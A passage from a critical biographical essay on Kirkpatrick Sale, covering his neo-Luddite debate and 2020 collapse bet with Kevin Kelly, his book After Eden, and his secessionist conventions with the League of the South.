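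In early 1995 he made the case in a different way, before an audience of 1,500 at New York's Town Hall, where he had four minutes to speak. According to his description in Elon University's database, he spent about a minute and a half explaining how the "technosphere" was destroying the biosphere, then smashed a computer with a sledgehammer, striking the screen once and the keyboard once. "It felt wonderful," he told Kelly, and some of the audience applauded. He was not recommending sabotage, and he told Chepesiuk that he knew nobody who believed smashing machines would slow down computerization. Sale smashed the computer as a demonstration, unlike the Luddites, who had broken particular machines to put pressure on particular employers.

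### The argument with Kevin Kelly

Kelly, who had written *Out of Control*, a book about technology that behaves like living things, was a good opponent for Sale. He came to Sale's apartment in Greenwich Village ready to argue. In his 2019 essay, Sale remembered the questions as hostile from the start.

Kelly's best argument appealed to Sale's own decentralism. In a passage kept by Elon University, Kelly told Sale that he was attacking the technology of the 1950s, which was centralized, uniform and passive, and that newer technology was becoming decentralized, varied and interactive, more like nature. If Kelly was right, Sale should have welcomed the change, since he had argued for local control for twenty years.

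In Elon University's extract of his exchange with Kelly, Sale answered that computers were designed to make production, consumption and distribution uniform, and that a few exceptions did not change "the overall nature of the industrial mechanism." When Kelly said that technology could become smarter and more organic, Sale replied that this meant using up the world's resources faster.

Each of them was partly right. Personal computers and the internet let millions of people publish without asking anyone's permission. But a handful of very large companies came to run the search engines, phones and data centers those people depend on, and Sale's remark about control of information looks shrewd today. In 2007 Turner suggested to Sale that the internet had spread Sale's ideas. Sale said that he had not seen this happen, and that online readers discarded ideas quickly.

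Sale and Kelly also disagreed about work. According to Slashdot's *A 25-Year-Old Bet Comes Due*, Sale believed that technology stole decent labor from people, while Kelly stressed what it helped people to make. The same dispute applies to the Luddites, because machines destroyed the croppers' trade but also created kinds of work that no cropper could have imagined. Kelly's point is strong for later generations, but it offers little to a fifty-year-old worker whose skill has just become worthless.

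Sale had the better of the argument about the Amish, at least at first. He said they keep the tools that improve their lives without endangering family and community, and refuse the ones that do harm, which he called "intelligent decision making." Their example shows that people can turn down one technology without rejecting all of them. But the Amish decide together, in small church communities with real authority over their members, and most people do not belong to anything like that. When Sale urged individuals to say "I will not myself buy into it," he was recommending a much weaker kind of refusal, since a person who refuses to own a computer will still have a computerized bank.

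The Amish judge each device separately, and some of them accept things that others refuse. Sale praised this method but did not apply it to computers. He said that their good uses were exceptions and that the system behind them was rotten, so no evidence about a particular use could change his conclusion.

Kelly expected that people would eventually "choose technology and civilization" and that the Luddites would be left behind. Sale had called civilization a catastrophe in the same interview. He wanted something closer to tribal life, which he told Kupfer meant life that was small-scale, communitarian and close to nature. Humans had lived that way for a million years, he argued, so it evidently worked. But in the hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have studied, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and most parents would escape that if they could.

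Sale had an answer to the argument from choice, though he gave it to Chepesiuk. People need vehicles, he said, because their society has put homes and businesses too far apart to walk. Once everyone else has a car and the shops have moved to the highway, a person has little choice but to buy one. This is probably his best argument about technology in general, because it explains how people can freely buy each new device and still end up with a result that none of them chose.

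Chepesiuk also pressed Sale about his own use of technology. Sale used a typewriter and a telephone, and knew that computers had helped to produce his books. He said that one has to make compromises, which is fair, since a critic who gave up every modern means of communication would have no readers. His explanation of where he drew the line was less convincing. He did not count typewriters and bicycles as high technology because they have no computers in them, but he answered "Perhaps" when Chepesiuk asked whether the world would be better off without them.

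Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* called the debate a "particularly disturbing example" of how people talked about technology, with one side for it and the other against. The debate ended with a $1,000 bet on whether civilization would collapse by 2020.

### The Unabomber

*Rebels Against the Future* came out in the spring of 1995. That September, The Washington Post printed a long manifesto against industrial society by the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and injured 23 since 1978. He was later identified as Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor. Glendinning (2012) recalls that the affair brought Sale's book extra attention.

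Sale agreed with part of the manifesto. He told Chepesiuk that its author "clearly understands" that a highly technological society has to limit people's freedom in order to function, and he too expected such a society to collapse. He rejected the bombs, and said that the neo-Luddite movement did too. His history of the Luddites had already distinguished between attacking machines and attacking people. In his account, the Luddites had broad public support while they attacked machines and began to lose it when they attacked people, which is a tactical argument against violence rather than a moral one. Sale also had less reason than Kaczynski to want to hasten the collapse, since he thought industrial civilization would probably destroy itself without help.

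### "After Eden"

In *After Eden* (2006), Sale moved the origin of the trouble back about 70,000 years. According to Richardson's review of the book in *PaleoAnthropology*, Sale argues that Indonesia's Toba volcano erupted around 71,000 years ago and chilled the planet, and that modern humans in Africa survived by making better blades and hunting large animals. To kill animals regularly, they had to suppress a natural reluctance, and so they came to see other creatures as objects for human use. They later hunted many of the large animals of Europe and the Americas to extinction. When game ran short, they took up farming, which Sale likens to declaring war on the world.

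Sale saw an alternative in *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that survived for well over a million years and, he believed, lived within nature without trying to dominate it. According to *After Eden* (Duke University Press, 2006), traces of that way of life survive in some tribal societies, in Hinduism and Buddhism, and in the environmental movement.

Some academics were impressed. Buscher, in *After Eden*, admitted he was no archaeologist but thought the central point impossible to ignore, and Steven Churchill, a biological anthropologist at Duke, suspected Sale was right in most of his conclusions. Richardson admired the writing and the documentation but was astonished by the chapter on *Homo erectus*. Sale filled the gaps in the fossil record with descriptions of living peoples such as the Mbuti of central Africa. Living hunter-gatherers are a doubtful guide to prehistoric ones,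 and more doubtful still for *Homo erectus*, which was a different species.

The date is also a problem. In 1997, nine years before the book, archaeologists reported wooden spears found among the remains of butchered horses at Schöningen in Germany. The spears are at least 200,000 years old, so people who were not modern humans were killing large animals long before Toba erupted. Yet in OpEdNews' *Kirkpatrick Sale Intvw Transcript* (2014), Sale still said that humans had lived for a million years or more without hunting.

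*After Eden* fits badly with what Sale had written about tribal societies. In *Again, the savage Indian*, published in June 2000, he attacked the anthropologist Shepard Krech, who argued that American Indians had helped to cause animal extinctions and destroy habitats. Sale called Krech's argument part of a conspiracy to discredit environmentalists and said that Indians had lived "in ecological harmony for many thousands of years" before Europeans arrived. He also objected, reasonably, that Krech had relied too heavily on the nineteenth century, when disease and the fur and hide trades had already wrecked Indian societies. But by 2014 Sale was saying that humans had driven all of North America's large animals to extinction, and those humans were the Indians' ancestors.

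Sale told OpEdNews that the first Americans paid a price for the extinctions but "not enough of a price to get them to change their minds." He therefore did not reconcile the two positions by saying that they learned from the disaster and changed their ways. In *survival strategies*, a friendly review in Resurgence, Glendinning warned that native people might object to being included in Sale's account of the road to modern domination.

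Sale also did not hold consistently to the distinction between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. In 2007 he told Turner that humans had used technology "against nature" from the beginning, and his chief example was the hand axe, the best-known tool of *Homo erectus*.

The book also weakens his older case for small communities. The hunters of *After Eden* lived in small groups, knew everyone around them, made their own tools from stone and wood, and had no state, corporations or machines. If they could still wipe out most of the large animals on a continent, then living on a human scale does not protect nature, and the village of 500 would need more than its small size to keep it from doing the same.

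## Secession and the bet that civilization would collapse by 2020

While tracing human domination of nature back to the Stone Age, Sale was also working on a political plan for the present. He told Turner in 2007 that his ideal was still a world of bioregions and communities of 500 people, but that "for the time being" people would have to look elsewhere for government on a human scale. He looked to secession, the peaceful withdrawal of a state or region from a larger country.

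### The meeting in Middlebury

Sale took up secession at a conference in Middlebury, Vermont, in November 2004, a few days after George W. Bush won re-election. According to Wilson, in *"Middlebury Declaration" Calls for Secession from Bush's America*, the organizers were a British group called Fourth World and the Second Vermont Republic, which wanted Vermont to be independent again, as it had been from 1777 to 1791. Sale gave the keynote speech. He remembered about 75 people attending, but Beirich, in *Second Vermont Republic Pushes For Independence of Vermont*, put the number at 35.

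By Sale's account, the participants settled on secession by elimination. They thought voting for Democrats or Republicans was futile because corporations paid for both parties' campaigns, and lobbying meant pleading with the same politicians. Ross Perot and Ralph Nader had run for president with plenty of publicity and still lost badly, because the two main parties had rigged the system against outsiders. The participants expected the government to crush an armed revolution, even one with trained militias and some weapons smuggled in from Canada. That left secession, which many of them at first thought was crazy.

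Secession has most of the same problems, though. Its supporters would have to win elections in their own state, and then the federal government would have to let the state go. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state cannot secede on its own, so leaving lawfully would probably require the consent of Congress, which the meeting had given up on. Sale said the Confederacy was "attacked ruthlessly," without mentioning that it had fired first, at Fort Sumter, and he hoped that an open and peaceful movement would fare better.

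In *The Middlebury Declaration*, Sale (2004) wrote that the American empire was fragile and "might well implode upon itself in the near future," in which case Washington might be too weak to stop anyone from leaving. The Middlebury Institute, a think tank on secession, followed in 2005. It was based in Sale's house in Cold Spring, New York, and he told Turner that he was its only scholar.

### Are small states more democratic?

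Sale argued that secession would make government more democratic. Each member of the House of Representatives represented nearly 700,000 people, which he thought made elections almost meaningless. If all fifty states seceded, they would average six million people each, which he called a workable number for democracy, as in Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland.

The arithmetic is right for 2007, when the country had about 300 million people. Sale could have made a stronger point, which is that a small country can give each representative few constituents without making its parliament unmanageable. Sweden's parliament had 349 members, or one for every 26,000 people. To match that, the House would need more than 11,000 members, too many to hold a debate.

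But six million is only an average. California had about 36 million people in 2007 and forty state senators, so each senator represented more people than a member of Congress did. Switzerland and Sweden each have more people than New York City had in 1982, when Sale said the city had no democracy. If those two countries are democracies, the limit he set in *Human Scale* was far too low. Most of the fifty new countries would also be far over that limit.

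He also chose his examples from among the best-governed countries in the world. The breakup of the Soviet Union, which he counted as a success for secession, is a fairer test because fifteen countries became independent at about the same time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became democracies, but Turkmenistan, with about five million people, became one of the most repressive dictatorships in the world. Small size is therefore compatible with democracy but does not produce it.

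State borders also fit badly with bioregionalism. The Connecticut River separates Vermont from New Hampshire, so an independent Vermont would put an international border through the river basin that Sale treated as a natural unit in 1983.

### Are they safer?

Turner asked whether small states would be easy to conquer. Sale repeated that small places have little worth stealing. He added that they are too weak to fight distant wars and "usually" less vulnerable than large ones. He listed Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Holland, Denmark, Iceland, Andorra, Malta and New Zealand as small states that had lasted.

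In 1940 Germany invaded two of the countries on that list, Holland and Denmark, and Britain occupied a third, Iceland. Sale did say that small states were not vulnerable "any more," and conquest has become much rarer since 1945. But since 1949 all three countries have belonged to NATO, which depends heavily on American forces, so they are weak evidence that small states would be safe after the United States broke up.

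Sale borrowed another argument from Leopold Kohr, who held that medieval Europe's small states fought only small wars. Large modern states have certainly fought the deadliest wars, but Germany was still divided into hundreds of territories when the Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of its people. The toll was so high partly because larger powers such as Sweden and France joined the war and fought it on German land.

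Sale was probably right that foreign enemies would have less reason to attack Vermont than the United States. His plan for defending the new countries is more worrying, since he expected American weapons to pass "into the hands of a number of states." If those included nuclear weapons, the world would gain several nuclear powers at once. After Ukraine left the Soviet Union, it had to decide whether to keep the nuclear weapons on its territory. It gave them up by 1996, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

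### The conventions and the League of the South

The institute held the First North American Secessionist Convention in Burlington, Vermont, in November 2006. The New York Sun's *Modern-Day Secessionists Will Hold a Conference on Leaving the Union* reported beforehand that the hotel room could hold about fifty people. According to the announcement *The Burlington Declaration* (2006), 43 people came, with delegates from sixteen organizations in eighteen states. The North American Secessionist Convention's *Burlington Declaration* (2006) sets out the principle they agreed on, that any political entity may peacefully separate from a larger one.

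Southern groups made up most of the crowd, according to Beirich. One of them, the League of the South, co-sponsored the second convention, in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in October 2007. The League wanted an independent South, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, had listed it as a hate group since 2000.

In the Middlebury Institute's *Second Secessionist Convention Report* (2007), Sale described an alliance of the "anti-authoritarian left and the anti-authoritarian right." He wrote that the delegates shared few views on abortion, gun control or immigration, but all opposed the American empire, the war in Iraq and the power of corporations. They declared the split between left and right "meaningless" and dead. Michael Hill, the League's president, explained in the Washington Times (2007) that such people could work together because, after independence, New Englanders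 could have gun control and Southerners could crack down on illegal immigration, and neither would have to live under the other's laws.

Sale also reported a poll in which 71 percent of Americans supposedly thought their system of government was broken beyond repair and 7 percent thought it could be fixed. He found this astonishing and should have checked it, because the two figures are almost certainly reversed. When CNN asked the question again in 2010, 81 percent thought the system was broken but fixable, and 5 percent thought it was beyond repair. Beirich cites a 2006 poll in which 8 percent of residents of Vermont, the movement's stronghold, were interested in secession.

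The League's views caused Sale much more trouble. The Southern Poverty Law Center pointed out in *New York Times Feature on Sale Left Out a Fact or Two* (2007) that Hill had called slavery "God-ordained" and vigorously opposed interracial marriage. Beirich adds that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, League members offered housing only to white families. Roane Carey, an editor at The Nation, where Sale was a contributing editor, told her that it was one thing to support local self-rule and quite another to "make nice" with people who used that language to bring back the Old South.

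Sale told The Associated Press that the League had "not done or said anything racist in its 14 years of existence." He added that the Southern Poverty Law Center called everybody racist, and that there were no doubt racists in the League, as there were everywhere. Even someone who distrusts the center's labels can find this reply unconvincing, because Hill was the League's president and was talking about the society it hoped to build.

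Thomas Naylor, who had founded the Second Vermont Republic and was Sale's closest ally, at first defended the League too. In July 2008 he changed his mind and urged it to renounce racism, recruit black members and give up the Confederate flag, the Southern Poverty Law Center reported in *Second Vermont Republic Calls on League of the South to Denounce Racism* (2008). According to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, white nationalist websites attacked Naylor for this, which suggests they saw the League as an ally. The break was short. In *Yankee Secessionist Back in Cahoots with Neo-Confederates* (2009), the center reported that Naylor and Sale were due to speak alongside scholars with past or present ties to the League at a secession conference in Charleston whose title included the phrase "Human Scale."

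The League became more openly extreme. American Nazis took part in a rally it organized in Tennessee in 2017, as Sisk (2017) reported in *White Nationalists Descend on Tennessee, Outnumbered by Counterprotesters*. In 2018 Hill called antisemitism "a White survival strategy," according to the ADL's *League of the South*. Sale was not responsible for what the League did ten years after Chattanooga, but his critics had judged the group more accurately than he had.

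Sale's attitude to the South had changed completely since *Power Shift*. According to Beirich, he told a League audience in 2007 that he had "the blood of the South" in his veins.

### "Emancipation Hell" and the protection of minorities

Sale later moved to South Carolina and began writing about the Civil War. Charleston City Paper's *Secession bad for America, bad for South Carolina* (2014) describes a 2011 newspaper article in which he denied that the conflict over slavery had caused the war. The columnist had read and respected Sale for years and was astounded.

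In its 1861 explanation for seceding, Mississippi's convention declared that the state's position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery." South Carolina's convention complained that Northern states were obstructing the return of people who had escaped slavery. That complaint is an awkward precedent for a decentralist, because South Carolina was objecting to other states using their own authority.

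In his self-published *Emancipation Hell* (2012), Sale called the results of Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation a tragedy. A version of that claim is defensible, since many freed people died of disease during the war and most never received any land. But state and local governments caused much of what followed. After federal troops stopped protecting black voters in the 1870s, Southern states took away their vote and imposed segregation.

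The same history raises a problem for decentralism in general. Sale assured readers in *Dwellers in the Land* that an oligarchic or theocratic region would do harm only within its own borders, but this would not protect the people living there. James Madison had argued in 1787 that a majority can more easily combine to oppress others in a small society than in a large one, where more groups have to agree. He was thinking mainly of property, but the argument fits the segregated South well. In Mississippi, about 7 percent of eligible black residents were registered to vote in 1964. After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the figure rose to nearly 60 percent within about two years.

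Sale's remedy was that unhappy people could move. Around six million black Southerners left the South between 1910 and 1970, and many found better lives. They could go to Chicago or New York because they were citizens of the same country. If the South had been a separate country, they would have needed a foreign government's permission, and Hill was already looking forward to tighter borders.

A decentralist can answer that national governments also persecute minorities. Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and the federal government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, when it was a small independent republic. Small places can treat people much better or much worse than the nation around them. This supports letting them protect people more than the nation does, but not less.

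Secession also raises a problem of consent. The Burlington delegates held that governments take their powers from the consent of their citizens, but in 1860 nearly three-fifths of South Carolina's people were enslaved, and nobody asked them whether to secede. At the Chattanooga banquet, Thomas Fleming, the editor of *Chronicles*, warned that there were bad secessions as well as good ones. By Sale's account, this made little impression on an audience that considered any secession legitimate, at least in North America. Fleming was right, and Sale needed some way to tell good secessions from bad ones. Front Porch Republic's *Into the Whirlpool* (2022) expressed hope that a renewed federalism could head off secession. That would give Sale less than he wanted, but it could return many powers to the states while national courts continued to protect individuals.

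### The bet with Kevin Kelly

Sale tied his hopes for secession to his belief that the existing order would not last. He had already bet that civilization would collapse by 2020 when he told Turner that he wanted the American empire to collapse, "as horrifying as that will be," because he saw no other way to save the planet and make room for small democracies.

Near the end of their 1995 interview for Wired, Kelly asked him to say how civilization would fall and when. Sale recalled in his 2019 essay for CounterPunch that he had given no thought to a date. He "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, quotes the three things that Sale predicted:

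- The dollar, the yen and the German mark would be worthless, with a disruption many times worse than the Depression.
- The poorest fifth or so of people within rich societies would rise in rebellion, and poor nations would rise against rich ones.
- Environmental disasters would occur on a significant scale. The ozone hole might make Australia unlivable, for example, and new diseases might do the same to Africa south of the Sahara.

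Kelly wrote a check for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three. Sale, who had about that much in his checking account, matched it. He reasoned that if he won, nobody would be around to collect, and if he lost, the dollar would not be worth much. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the checks.

The 2019 essay gives a somewhat better prediction than the one Sale made in 1995. It includes global warming and melting ice, but his original example for Australia was the ozone hole, a danger that had since lessened thanks to the Montreal Protocol.

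The essay also previewed the evidence for *The Collapse of 2020*, a short book he self-published. His evidence on heat was strong, since the five hottest years on record had been the last five, but the rest was weaker. He cited a global debt of $247 trillion, but every debt is also somebody's asset, so the total does not show that a crash is near. He linked nearly 300 million migrants to war and disorder, although only about a tenth of the world's migrants were refugees. He admitted that the collapse had not come yet.

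### Patrick's ruling

Patrick gave his decision on December 31, 2020, and scored the bet like a boxing match. He gave Sale the environmental round because, after a year of fires, floods, severe hurricanes and near-record heat, he thought the world was at least close to a global disaster. Kelly easily won the economic round, since the leading currencies were sound and the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000. Patrick called the round on war between rich and poor a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk," weighing the growing middle class in China and India against terrorism, protests over police abuses, and armed supporters of Donald Trump.

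Sale had predicted a "convergence" of three disasters, which meant he needed all three to win. At most two had occurred, so Kelly won, though Patrick called it "a squeaker."

Patrick was generous to Sale. Australia was livable in 2020, and the population of Africa had nearly doubled since 1995. The unrest Patrick described was real, but little of it was a rebellion of the poor against the rich. Over the same 25 years, the share of people living in extreme poverty had fallen from about 30 percent to under 10 percent.

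Covid-19 was Sale's best evidence. Kelly granted that the pandemic was an environmental disaster that killed millions, and that Sale had come close in predicting new diseases. But scientists had produced vaccines in less than a year, and much of the economy had kept running with people at home. Kelly saw this as a sign of "how well civilization is working." That is too cheerful a view of 2020, but a society that can respond this way has not collapsed.

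Sale refused to accept the ruling, arguing that the trend of disasters was closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. A trend could have justified a later date, but the bet was about 2020. Some online biographies add that he agreed a year later to pay $2,000, but the article they cite appeared five days after the ruling, so it cannot be the source. The sum may come from Kelly's offer of a new double-or-nothing bet on the state of the world in 25 years. Sale did not take it up, but this is little evidence of how confident he was, since he was 83. Kelly's own forecast included the claim that war between nations would be rare, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine fourteen months later.

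John Michael Greer, who also writes about the decline of industrial society, has made the most useful criticism of the bet. In *Not the Monthly Post*, Greer agrees that there is a strong case against endless material growth, and thinks that Sale "didn't lose by that much." But he thinks Sale was wrong to conclude that industrial society would therefore crash soon. Even if growth has to stop, a society might level off or decline slowly over centuries. To predict the date of a crash, Sale would have needed to know how much the world could bear, how fast it was approaching that limit, and whether people would change course. He had not worked these out when he chose 2020, a number that reminded him of an eye test.

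### Writing since 2021

Sale returned to his oldest political theme in *No More Mushrooms* (2021), a book about life without government. In 2023 he published his CounterPunch essay on SDS and *In the Beginning*, a collection of what he calls essay-poems. None of these works is about artificial intelligence.
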